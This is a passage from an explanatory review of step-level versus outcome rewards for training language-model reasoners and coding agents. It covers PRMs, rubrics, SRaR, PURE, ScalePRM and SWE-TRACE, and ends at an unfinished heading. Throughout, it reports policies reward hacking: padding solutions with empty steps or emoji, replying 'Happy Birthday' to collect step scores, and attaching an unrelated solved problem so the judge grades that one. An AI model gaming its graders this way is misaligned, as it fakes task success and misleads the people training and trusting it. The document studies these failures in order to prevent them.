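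The same supplement reports that in DeepSeek's early experiments, outcome rewards did not meaningfully improve the performance of 7- and 16-billion-parameter models on AIME, a hard high-school mathematics competition. These models repeated themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Most published comparisons of step and outcome rewards use models at the small end of this range, so their results may not hold for larger ones.

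### When step scores made training worse

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, measured the kind of hacking that DeepSeek later described. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points. In some runs they added a learned reward, either an outcome model's score for the whole solution or a PRM's score of up to 1 for each step. The PRM was trained on labels generated automatically with Math-Shepherd's method.

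| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + outcome model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + PRM, after 1 pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Correct answer + normalised PRM, after 2 passes | 29.7% |
| Correct answer + normalised PRM, after 5 passes | 12.4% |
| Correct answer + PRM with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + PRM with Delta | 30.7% |
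| Correct answer + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The outcome model made no difference. Gao and colleagues suspect this was because the answer check already provided the same information more accurately. The PRM seriously harmed training, because the policy learned to write many short steps that contained no mistakes but did nothing to solve the problem. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the PRM scored above 0.9. It then continued with single words and an emoji, each of which still received a small reward. The rewards added up to 146, so the 5 points for a correct answer hardly mattered.

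Normalising the step scores as *DeepSeekMath* did only delayed the collapse. A fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length didn't reliably help either. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both could still reward the padded version more than the original.

The team's two repairs put a ceiling on what a policy can earn from steps. Let $s_k$ be the PRM's score after step k. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every score and replaces anything positive with zero:

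$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps lose points, so padding can't raise the total.

*Delta* rewards a step with the difference between its own score and the next step's:

$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the PRM because the answer check covers it. Suppose the PRM scores four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The Delta rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. They add up to the first step's score, 0.9, and would do so however many steps followed. PPO credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, which is 0.9 for the first step, 0.8 for the second and 0.3 for the third. The policy still learns which steps the PRM rated highly, but it gains nothing by adding more of them.

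With both repairs, the PRM improved accuracy by 0.9 points over the answer check alone. It also helped the five other models the team trained, except for one model's accuracy when it always picked the most likely next token. Gao and colleagues conclude that a carefully designed step reward is worth having. Someone who prefers outcome rewards could answer that 0.9 points is a small gain for the work of training a second model and labelling its data. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) likewise describes step feedback as a cause of needlessly long reasoning when nothing constrains the solution as a whole. But all these runs had access to correct answers, so they don't show how learned rewards compare on tasks where no other reward is available.

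### Learning to judge steps from final answers

Good reasoning may require the ability to recognise a bad step, but a policy might learn this without step rewards. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 83.5 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 83.7, although neither was trained as a process reward model (PRM). The best PRM, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 78.3, and the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5.

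The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues describe R1 as a product of pure reinforcement learning, which is true only of R1-Zero. R1 and QwQ also reason at length before giving a verdict, while the PRMs return scores directly. Long reasoning may matter more than how a model acquired it. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of its own, scored 76.7, while an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 49.3.

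More direct evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and tested it during training. Its accuracy at solving problems and its ability to judge solution steps rose together, and on GSM8K and MATH its judging improved sharply within the first 80 training steps.

Feng and colleagues also found that models judged solutions better when they could solve the problem themselves. Calculated from their counts, R1's judging accuracy was 82% on problems it had solved and 69% on problems it had not. They take this as evidence that solving and judging are linked skills, though harder problems would probably make a model worse at both anyway.

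The models were worst at this kind of judging where a policy would need it most. QwQ solved one competition problem in only 3 of 64 attempts, but it accepted 55 of those attempts when grading them, and just 2 of the 55 were correct. R1 accepted 39 of its own attempts at the same problem, and 10 of those were correct.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that reasons about a solution, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if not, whatever the step labels. Because GRPO reinforces the whole output, training also strengthens the reasoning and step labels that came with a correct prediction. Training with 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, above every trained PRM in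 the comparison. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without this training. In a separate comparison using a different version of the 4-billion-parameter model, this method scored 77.7, while a PRM built from sampled step labels scored 61.7.

The team derived a condition under which this should work:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the judge's written reasoning Z adds about the correctness of the steps, Y, to what the model's internal representation R held before it began reasoning. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome D before reasoning, the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the judge knew which steps were correct.

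Suppose that half the solutions are correct and the judge can't tell which without reasoning, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After reasoning, it is wrong 10% of the time, which corresponds to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the steps fully determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the steps would still leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the bound is negative and doesn't show that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

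Tasks in which an agent uses tools over many turns are closer to the second case, because an agent can recover from a bad action or fail after a series of good ones. Gains on these tasks were much smaller, with the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy at finding the first error rising from 43.7% to 49.1%. Training on outcome labels therefore seems to produce good step judgement in mathematics but only modest gains in longer, messier tasks. Fan and colleagues' method also weakens one of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs, because it produces a good step judge without step labels.

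### Can totals reveal the value of each step?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) mathematically analyzed learning from a fixed set of past attempts, each H steps long and labelled only with its total reward. They assumed that the total is the sum of a separate reward for each step. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals. It then passes these inferred rewards to any standard algorithm that learns from step rewards.

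Comparing the total scores of whole attempts can show which steps are better. Suppose a task begins with action a or b and ends with action c or d. The attempt a-c scores 0.9, b-c scores 0.5, a-d scores 0.5 and b-d scores 0.1. Comparing a-c with b-c shows that a adds 0.4 more than b, and comparing a-c with a-d shows that c adds 0.4 more than d. The totals don't determine how much of the 0.9 comes from a and how much from c, but a-c is the best choice regardless.

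The main theorem limits the error of this method. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true expected total for a policy $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the inferred step rewards, and $n$ is the number of attempts. $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant".

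The important quantity, C, measures how well the data cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a given situation and how often the data include that action in that situation. Suppose the data came from flipping a coin between a good and a bad action at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses the good one. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, C is 2, while the same ratio for complete attempts is 2 to the power of 20, or about a million. Researchers had generally expected learning from totals to depend on the ratio for complete attempts. Jia and colleagues proved that the ratio for single steps is enough, and concluded that any gap in practice "likely stems from algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties".

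This advantage largely disappears for a language model that generates one token at a time, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The model's situation is the whole text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never reach the same situation afterward. In the small example, c after a and c after b would be different actions in different situations, and comparing them would no longer isolate the value of a. By the end of a response, C is as large as the ratio for complete attempts.

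The assumption that rewards add up also fits mathematics poorly, because one mistake can ruin a solution. For tasks that succeed only if every step does, Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from outcomes can require on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even when C is at most 2. If the data come from random choices between two actions and only one sequence works, nearly every attempt fails, and the failures provide almost no information. A policy that already succeeds fairly often avoids this worst case, so outcome rewards suit capable base models best. Ren and Xie also showed that even when rewards do add up, the number of attempts needed to learn from totals grows with $H^4$, compared with a known lower bound of $H^3$ for step rewards. For a task of 100 steps, that could mean 100 times as many attempts.

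A policy that collects new data as it learns faces similar limits. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that outcome rewards are almost as informative as step rewards when some distribution of data can cover everything the candidate policies might do. But they constructed two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward function if the learner sees only outcomes, and roughly quadratically if it sees step rewards.

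The theory may not fully apply to current training, because GRPO doesn't infer step rewards from totals and so may not extract the information that the theorem shows the totals contain. But the theorem also compares totals with perfectly accurate step rewards, and a real PRM makes mistakes that a policy can exploit, which favors outcome grading. The theorem gives reason to doubt the need to pay for step labels, but the method still uses step rewards, which it reconstructs from outcomes.

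Jia and colleagues also examined step rewards estimated by sampling completions, as in Math-Shepherd. They proved that rewarding a step for how much it changes the expected final result leads to the best policy. Rewarding it for the expected result itself can lead to a worse one, because a mediocre step then gets credit for the progress made by earlier steps.

### Partial credit without steps

Rubrics avoid DeepSeek's first two objections to PRMs. The criteria describe the finished output, so nobody has to divide the reasoning into steps or decide whether an idea was good before seeing where it led. The policy can guess, backtrack and use methods that the rubric's author never considered. Nearly complete answers still earn partial credit. Rubrics also work for medical advice, reports and other tasks that have no single correct answer, as the experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* showed. A rubric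 score can't exceed 1, so a policy can't keep raising it by adding steps the way Gao's policy did.

DeepSeek's third objection also applies to LLM judges, because they are learned models that a policy can exploit. The *Nature* supplement reports that model graders resisted reward hacking when they compared a response with a known correct answer. These graders worked particularly well when the answer was a phrase or a sentence, but generalised poorly to open-ended questions and long-form writing. R1's success is therefore strong evidence for checking answers, but much weaker evidence for grading with rubrics.

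A rubric also differs from a step reward in the detail it provides. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as a sum over time, $\sum_t r_t$, in which each term scores the reasoning up to a given moment. A rubric reward is also a sum, $\sum_k w_k g_k$ before scaling, but each term scores a quality of the output. Each $r_t$ is tied to a point in the rollout, so the algorithm can reinforce or discourage that part. The verdict $g_k$ isn't tied to any point in the rollout, and GRPO uses only the total.

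Suppose a policy makes 30 searches and writes a memo about bus ridership in a city. The rubric gives 4 points for the latest ridership figure, 3 for explaining why it changed, 2 for naming sources and 1 for keeping to a page. The policy makes three attempts:

- Attempt A takes its figure from the wrong year's table in search 12 but does everything else well, and scores 0.6.
- Attempt B meets every criterion and scores 1.
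- Attempt C has the wrong figure and no explanation, and scores 0.3.

Checking only the ridership figure would give A and C the same reward, while the rubric correctly ranks A higher. But A's score is slightly below the group's average of 0.63 and doesn't show which part of the attempt went wrong, so GRPO makes everything in A a little less likely, including the 29 good searches.

A step reward could penalise search 12 by itself. It might also approve every step of attempt C that the policy actually took, because leaving out an explanation doesn't happen at any particular moment. Length, and consistency between the start and end of a document, are also easier to judge in the finished output. The two kinds of detail are independent, and a reward can have either, both or neither:

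| Reward | Detail about qualities of the output | Detail about moments in the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | No | No |
| Rubric for the final output | Yes | No |
| PRM score for each step | No | Yes |
| Rubric applied at each step | Yes | Yes |

Training over many attempts can partly make up for not knowing which step led to a low score. If the wrong table appears mostly in low-scoring memos and sound searches appear in good and bad memos alike, the updates will on average discourage only the use of the wrong table. This takes more attempts as the number of steps grows, and each attempt at a long task takes a lot of compute. Outcome grading is therefore easiest to defend for short tasks and for tasks where most of the work appears in the output, such as proofs and essays. It is harder to defend when hundreds of actions lead to a one-line answer, because the judge then has very little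 to grade.

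## The case for rewarding the steps as well

Most researchers who favour step rewards want to keep the score for the final output and add step rewards to it, because a single score applies equally to every part of a rollout, however detailed the rubric. Their recent experiments measure the harm this does and test step rewards that are harder to hack than the ones DeepSeek abandoned. Some of these methods have a judge examine the steps but still give each rollout only one score. Results from those methods support the weaker claim that a grader should examine the steps, not that every step needs its own reward.

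### How often one score points the wrong way

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode off, and had a language model judge every step. Their breakdown covers 997 of the solutions.

| Final answer | Steps | Solutions | Total steps | Steps that get the wrong signal |
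|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All right | 194 | 1,012 | None |
| Right | Some wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 wrong steps rewarded |
| Wrong | All right | 18 | 101 | 101 right steps penalised |
| Wrong | Some wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,521 right steps penalised |

Of the 1,928 steps in solutions with right answers, 350 (18.2%) were wrong. Of the 3,252 steps in solutions with wrong answers, 1,622 (49.9%) were right. An outcome reward would therefore push 1,972 of the 5,180 steps (38%) in the wrong direction.

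The 49.9% figure is probably too high for this purpose. The judge's instructions were to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that reasons properly from an earlier mistake counts as right. In the mask problem, an attempt that wrongly finds 5 masks a day and then doubles that to 10 would get credit for the doubling. The human labellers for PRM800K stopped at the first mistake, so they didn't have to grade such steps. The judge also found no wrong steps in 18 solutions with wrong answers, which suggests that it missed some errors or that some solutions stopped too early.

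Even accurate counts of misplaced rewards and penalties would measure noise in the reward more than harm to the policy, because these errors partly cancel over many rollouts. The noise matters to the extent that a policy trains better without it.

### Tying each criterion to a step

Xie and colleagues tested this with a method called Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR). To write the rubrics, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved each problem several times, then listed the differences between its right and wrong solutions in at most eight lines per problem. A *Suggest* line describes a step that a good solution takes, a *Pitfall* describes a common mistake, and a *Bonus* describes an especially clever approach. The dataset covers about 16,000 problems.

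The policy has to write its solution under numbered step headings. For each rubric item, a 20-billion-parameter judge decides whether the item applies and names the step it belongs to. The Suggest items share 0.8 points, the Bonus items share 1 point and the Pitfalls share a penalty of 1 point. Adding up the points for step k of rollout i gives $d_{k,i}$. The advantage for every token in that step is then

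$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage, based almost entirely on whether the final answer is right. The second compares the step's rubric points with those of the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. If every rollout earns the same points at that step, the second term is zero.

One problem in the dataset gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the two equations gives 12, expanding the product gives xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtracting 2 gives the answer, 10. The rubric has a Suggest item for each of these three steps, worth 0.27 each, and a Pitfall worth −1 for losing the 2 in the expansion. Suppose that four attempts all multiply correctly in step 1, but one loses the 2 in step 2 and answers 12. Leaving the Bonus item aside, the advantages are:

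| Attempt | From the outcome | From the rubric, step 1 | From the rubric, step 2 | Total, step 1 | Total, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound attempts | +0.58 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +1.15 |
| The attempt that loses the 2 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −3.46 |

Training now discourages the slip twice as strongly as the rest of the failed attempt. But that attempt's first step was good and still gets −1.73, because every attempt did it well and the rubric therefore adds nothing to offset the outcome penalty. Under SRaR, a good step in a failed solution avoids the penalty only if enough of the other attempts did that step worse.

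Training with SRaR nevertheless produced better policies than training on whole-response rubric scores. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks. The last two rows use the same rubrics and the same judge, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of tying scores to steps.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Answer check, GRPO | 58.5 | 61.7 |
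| Answer check, DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric items tied to steps | 72.5 | 75.8 |

SRaR gained 3.6 points over whole-response scoring on the smaller model and 2.8 on the larger. Whole-response scoring gained only 1.7 and 0.8 points over the best answer check, so most of the rubric's benefit came from applying it to steps.

Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to solution length, since credit assignment should matter more when there are more steps. The 8-billion-parameter model's results fit this explanation well. The lead on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, grew from 0.7 points on the easiest fifth of problems to 13.4 on the hardest fifth, and there was no gain on Minerva Math, where solutions averaged only 1.6 steps. The larger model's results fit poorly. It gained 6.6 points on Minerva Math and less than a point on each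 of the four benchmarks other than Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

Removing the method's comparison across rollouts lowered accuracy to 56.8, and the policy began writing everything as a single step. Removing the step headings lowered accuracy to 67.9, about the same as with an answer check. Normalising the outcome and rubric rewards together instead of separately lowered it by only half a point, although Xie and colleagues present the separation as the protection against rubric hacking.

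The SRaR paper also argues that whole-response rubrics teach policies to second-guess themselves endlessly, because the rubrics reward visible checking. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of responses from the policy trained with whole-response scores got stuck in loops, compared with 26.5% under SRaR. But the untrained model looped even more often, in 56.8% of its responses. Whole-response training changed the kind of looping, raising the number of self-correction phrases from 0.9 per response to 25.4. SRaR's policy averaged 14.8.

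Some of DeepSeek's objections to PRMs still apply. SRaR relies on headings that the policy writes, and a long, free-form chain of thought doesn't have them. Step 2 in one attempt may also cover the same work as step 3 in another, so comparing same-numbered steps can be misleading. The judge and human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether an item applied, but only 80.7% of the time on which step it belonged to. Outside mathematics, Xie and colleagues tested only code generation, where SRaR did best on three of four benchmarks.

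### Why sums invite hacking

The policy that Gao and colleagues trained learned to pile up empty steps because each one added a little reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the fault lies mainly in adding the rewards up. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus all the later ones, so the possible total grows with the number of steps. Their method, PURE, credits a step with the lowest reward still to come. If $r_i$ is the PRM's reward for step i, and w is the worst step of n, the credit for step t is

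$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The idea comes from how developers often use PRMs to choose among finished solutions. They rank each solution by its weakest step, because the reasoning is usually no better than that step.

Suppose a solution has three steps. It states a sensible plan, makes a serious mistake, and then tidies up the result.

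| | Step 1: plan | Step 2: mistake | Step 3: tidying up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM reward | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Credit by sum | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Credit by minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

With sums, the plan and the tidying up both get positive credit, although the solution is wrong. The policy can also get more credit by adding planning steps. Two more at 0.8 each would raise the first step's credit from 0.6 to 2.2 without bringing the solution closer to being right. With the minimum, the first step's credit stays at −0.6 however many planning steps come before the mistake.

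Cheng and colleagues found this pattern in a real rollout with three planning steps followed by six steps of a flawed solution. Summing the rewards made the planning more likely and the solution less likely, and a policy trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. PURE prevents this with little new code. It multiplies each reward by a weight close to 1 for the lowest reward and close to 0 for the others, so the ordinary sum is close to the minimum.

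Using the minimum loses much of the detail that made step rewards attractive. In the example, the good plan gets the same −0.6 as the mistake, just as it would share the blame under an outcome reward. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is justified because the earlier steps led the policy to the mistake. But Xie and colleagues count a correct step before an error as wrongly penalised. PURE is therefore stronger evidence that policies can be trained safely against PRMs than that PRMs solve credit assignment.

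The experiments used about 8,000 problems from MATH and a PRM trained on PRM800K. The results are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer check on every problem | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
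| PRM, minimum, plus answers for 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

When the team summed the rewards instead, training collapsed by step 25. By step 80 the average score was around 30, well below where the model had started. When the team used the minimum, PRM rewards alone did about as well as checking every answer, and they reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in roughly 30% of the training steps.

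Adding answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems gave the best result with all three models. The headline score of 53.3 overstates the benefit because most of that model's lead comes from AMC23, a 40-question test where it scored 82.5% and the other two trained versions scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions average 46.0, 45.4 and 45.3. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because its 3.8-point gain over the answer check is spread across four of the five benchmarks.

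Taking the minimum delayed hacking but did not end it. When the PRM was the only source of reward, every run eventually went wrong. In one run, the PRM's rewards began to climb at training step 270 while true accuracy fell sharply, because the policy had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows, and a greeting scores well because it contains no mathematical errors. Taking the minimum doesn't help when a response has only one step, since the minimum is then that step's score. Adding a modest number of known answers prevented this hacking, because a greeting never matches the answer.

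Checking final answers against known ones also misses some bad responses. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses no reward, but the policy then produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

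PRIME, a method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, tackles hacking by updating the step scorer throughout training. The scorer is itself a language model, and it learns only from whether final answers are right. Its reward for a token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

This is positive when the scorer, $\pi_\phi$, assigns the token a higher probability than a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, does. The constant β sets the scale. The answer check already labels each new rollout, so PRIME can keep retraining the scorer on the policy's latest outputs without any step labels. That addresses DeepSeek's complaint about the cost of labelling but not its complaint about extra computation. PRIME also needs an answer for every problem. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a PRIME-trained model based on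 Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9, compared with 48.3 for their version trained with an answer check and 49.3 for their PRM-only version, though the PRIME model had trained on different data.

### A judge that checks the steps but gives one verdict

A judge can also read every step and then return a single verdict on the solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested how much reading the steps helps. They built their judges without human labels or known answers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked each solution 16 times, a majority vote determined whether each step was correct, and a 14-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the results.

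They trained three versions of the judge. The first gives only a final yes or no. The second marks each step right or wrong before its final verdict, and the third also explains each mark. GRPO then used the final verdict as the reward for the whole rollout. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned to write its solutions in marked steps and then trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The averages below cover MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

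| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 29.7% |
| Judge with final verdict only | 33.5% |
| Judge that marks each step | 34.0% |
| Match with the known answer | 38.0% |
| Judge that marks and explains each step | 41.1% |

The policy trained with the step-checking judge scored 7.6 points higher than the one trained with the outcome-only judge, and 3.1 points higher than the one trained by checking its answers against known ones. One possible reason is that the step-checking judge gives no credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning, which an answer check can't detect.

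However, marking the steps added only half a point by itself, and nearly all of the gain came from having the judge explain its marks. The experiment has no judge that reasons in writing about a solution without going step by step, so it can't show whether the steps matter or whether a judge does better whenever it writes out its reasoning first. The judge that explained its marks was also slightly worse at finding the first error in a solution, with an F1 score of 65.7 on ProcessBench against 67.5 for the one that didn't. As with the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues compared, skill at finding errors didn't predict usefulness elsewhere.

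The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the paper's table of final scores, the policy trained with the explaining judge averages 45.1% on the same three benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for the policy trained on known answers and 42.1% for the one trained with the judge that only marks steps. Each AIME competition has 30 questions, and the explaining judge's policy beat the known-answer policy by one question in each competition. Across six benchmarks, it averaged 47.4% against the known-answer policy's 43.9% and scored higher on every one, so the advantage is probably real but small. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model working on mathematics.

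Rahman and colleagues then tried using the judge's marks to reward individual steps. Their most successful method, *selective advantage*, gives each step the advantage of the whole rollout, or zero if the step's mark conflicts with that advantage. In the mask problem, the solution that reached 12 despite containing "there are 2 days in a day" had an advantage of +1, so its good first step would keep the +1 and its absurd second step would get 0. The attempt that found 6 masks a day and then multiplied by 3 had an advantage of −1, so its good first step would get 0 and its second step would keep the −1. This method comes closer than SRaR or PURE to not penalizing good steps in failed attempts, and it raised average accuracy from 41.1% to 44.0%.

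The other ways of using the marks did no better than the single verdict, and some did worse. When 40% of the reward came from the fraction of steps marked correct, the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the fraction. When the method divided step rewards by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step. The judge found fewer errors in long solutions, so selective advantage also led to padding unless the team penalised extra steps. Gao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found the same exploits, so explaining the marks doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the steps.

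The policy could also exploit a single verdict. Before the team restricted the format, it learned to attach an unrelated problem it had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero.

### Proofs, where the output is the reasoning

Grading the result and grading the work are mostly the same when the task is to write a proof, because there is no short answer to check and a true conclusion reached by a faulty argument does not count. DeepSeek built DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, around this kind of grading. A judge reads the entire proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

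DeepSeek trained the judge to match scores that experts had given. A judge trained only this way could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it listed, so the team added a second judge that checks whether the reported problems exist. The policy earns most of its reward from the quality of its proof and the rest from assessing that proof accurately, which rewards it for finding and fixing its own mistakes before finishing. With a lot of compute at test time, the system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

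This is strong evidence that a model's judgement of reasoning can support training at a high level, but much weaker evidence for rewarding steps separately, because each proof gets only one score. That score gives the policy an incentive to reason validly, which was one of the original reasons for process rewards, but it doesn't identify where the reasoning went wrong. Grading proofs also avoids the risks of grading a model's private reasoning, since a proof is written for others to read.

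### Coding agents and other long tasks

The argument for step rewards should be strongest for agents that take dozens of actions before producing a result. A typical coding agent receives a bug report, searches a repository, edits files, runs tests and submits a patch, which hidden tests then accept or reject. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected rollouts of this kind that averaged 47.5 turns and about 21,000 tokens. They describe two weaknesses in a pass/fail reward. If every rollout in a group fails, the policy learns nothing, even if the agent found the bug in some of them. And a patch that passes by luck earns the same reward as one the agent submitted after reproducing the bug and verifying the fix.

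The rubric scores how carefully the agent works. One of its seven parts, with 15% of the weight, covers the patch. The other six cover the agent's efforts to check its own work, such as whether its tests reproduce the reported bug and whether it pays attention when they fail. The judge reads the whole record along with the official tests and the correct patch, but it must not require the agent to make the same edit. It also must not take off points just because error messages appear, since errors are a normal part of debugging. It should penalise an agent that ignores a failure or submits despite it.

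The judge's seven marks combine into a single score between 0 and 1 for the whole rollout. This is a process reward, because it scores how the agent worked, but it assigns credit to individual actions no better than a pass or fail does. It can distinguish a careful failure from a careless one, but it still gives the 20th action and the 40th the same advantage.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 61.4% before this training. Reinforcement learning on test results raised that to 69.1%, while training with the process rubric reached 69.7%. The difference is three issues, too small to credit to the rubric with any confidence. The training on test results also used a sampling method that keeps generating rollouts until a group has a reasonable mix of passes and failures. This leaves fewer groups in which every rollout fails, so it may have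 dealt with much of the problem the rubric addresses.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, at the phone maker vivo, give each software issue its own rubric. A model writes criteria for which files and functions the agent should examine, what kind of change it should make, whether it avoids pointless repeated testing, and how many steps it should need. The paper's abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but during training the reward model waits for the rollout to finish and gives it one score, s, between 0 and 1. The reward combines this with the test result:

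$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\, s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\, s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases}$$

The constant γ lies between one half and 1, so any passing rollout earns more than any failing one. With γ at 0.7, a disciplined rollout that fails the tests but scores 0.9 on the rubric earns 0.27, while a sloppy one that passes and scores 0.4 earns 0.82. An agent can't make up for failing the tests by appearing diligent, as it could if the two scores were added with more weight on the rubric than on the tests.

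The guarantee protects the ranking but not the size of the updates. Suppose a group has two rollouts that both fail, with rubric scores of 0.5 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.15 and 0.18, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages are −1 and +1. In groups where every rollout fails or every rollout passes, the judge's scores alone determine what the policy learns, and a tiny difference between two scores has the same effect as the difference between a pass and a failure in another group of two. These are also the groups for which Han and colleagues most want the rubric, because test results provide no signal.

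Both projects estimate the value of individual steps but use the estimates outside reinforcement learning. In SWE-TRACE, the trained reward model scores possible next actions when the agent is working on a new issue, so the agent can drop weak options before spending time on them. Peng and colleagues use step values to choose which parts of failed rollouts to imitate. The model that produced a rollout reads the whole record, including the test results, and estimates how likely the agent was to succeed at key points. Training then uses only the stretches in which the estimate rises.

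If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.35 when the agent finds the right file, then falls to 0.1 after a bad edit, the policy learns from the search but not from the edit. This method uses about 32,500 failed rollouts that most developers would discard. Peng and colleagues consider the estimates well calibrated because 98.9% of them rise during exploration and fall near the end. But the outcome of each rollout is already available to the model, so its estimates would probably end low whether or not it had identified the action that caused the failure.

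## The case for checks that do not rest on a model's judgement

Whether a judge grades steps or final outputs, a policy can learn to raise its score without doing better work. Some researchers therefore want rewards to come from rules and tests that persuasive text can't influence, with a judge used only for what nothing else can check.

### Karpathy's argument

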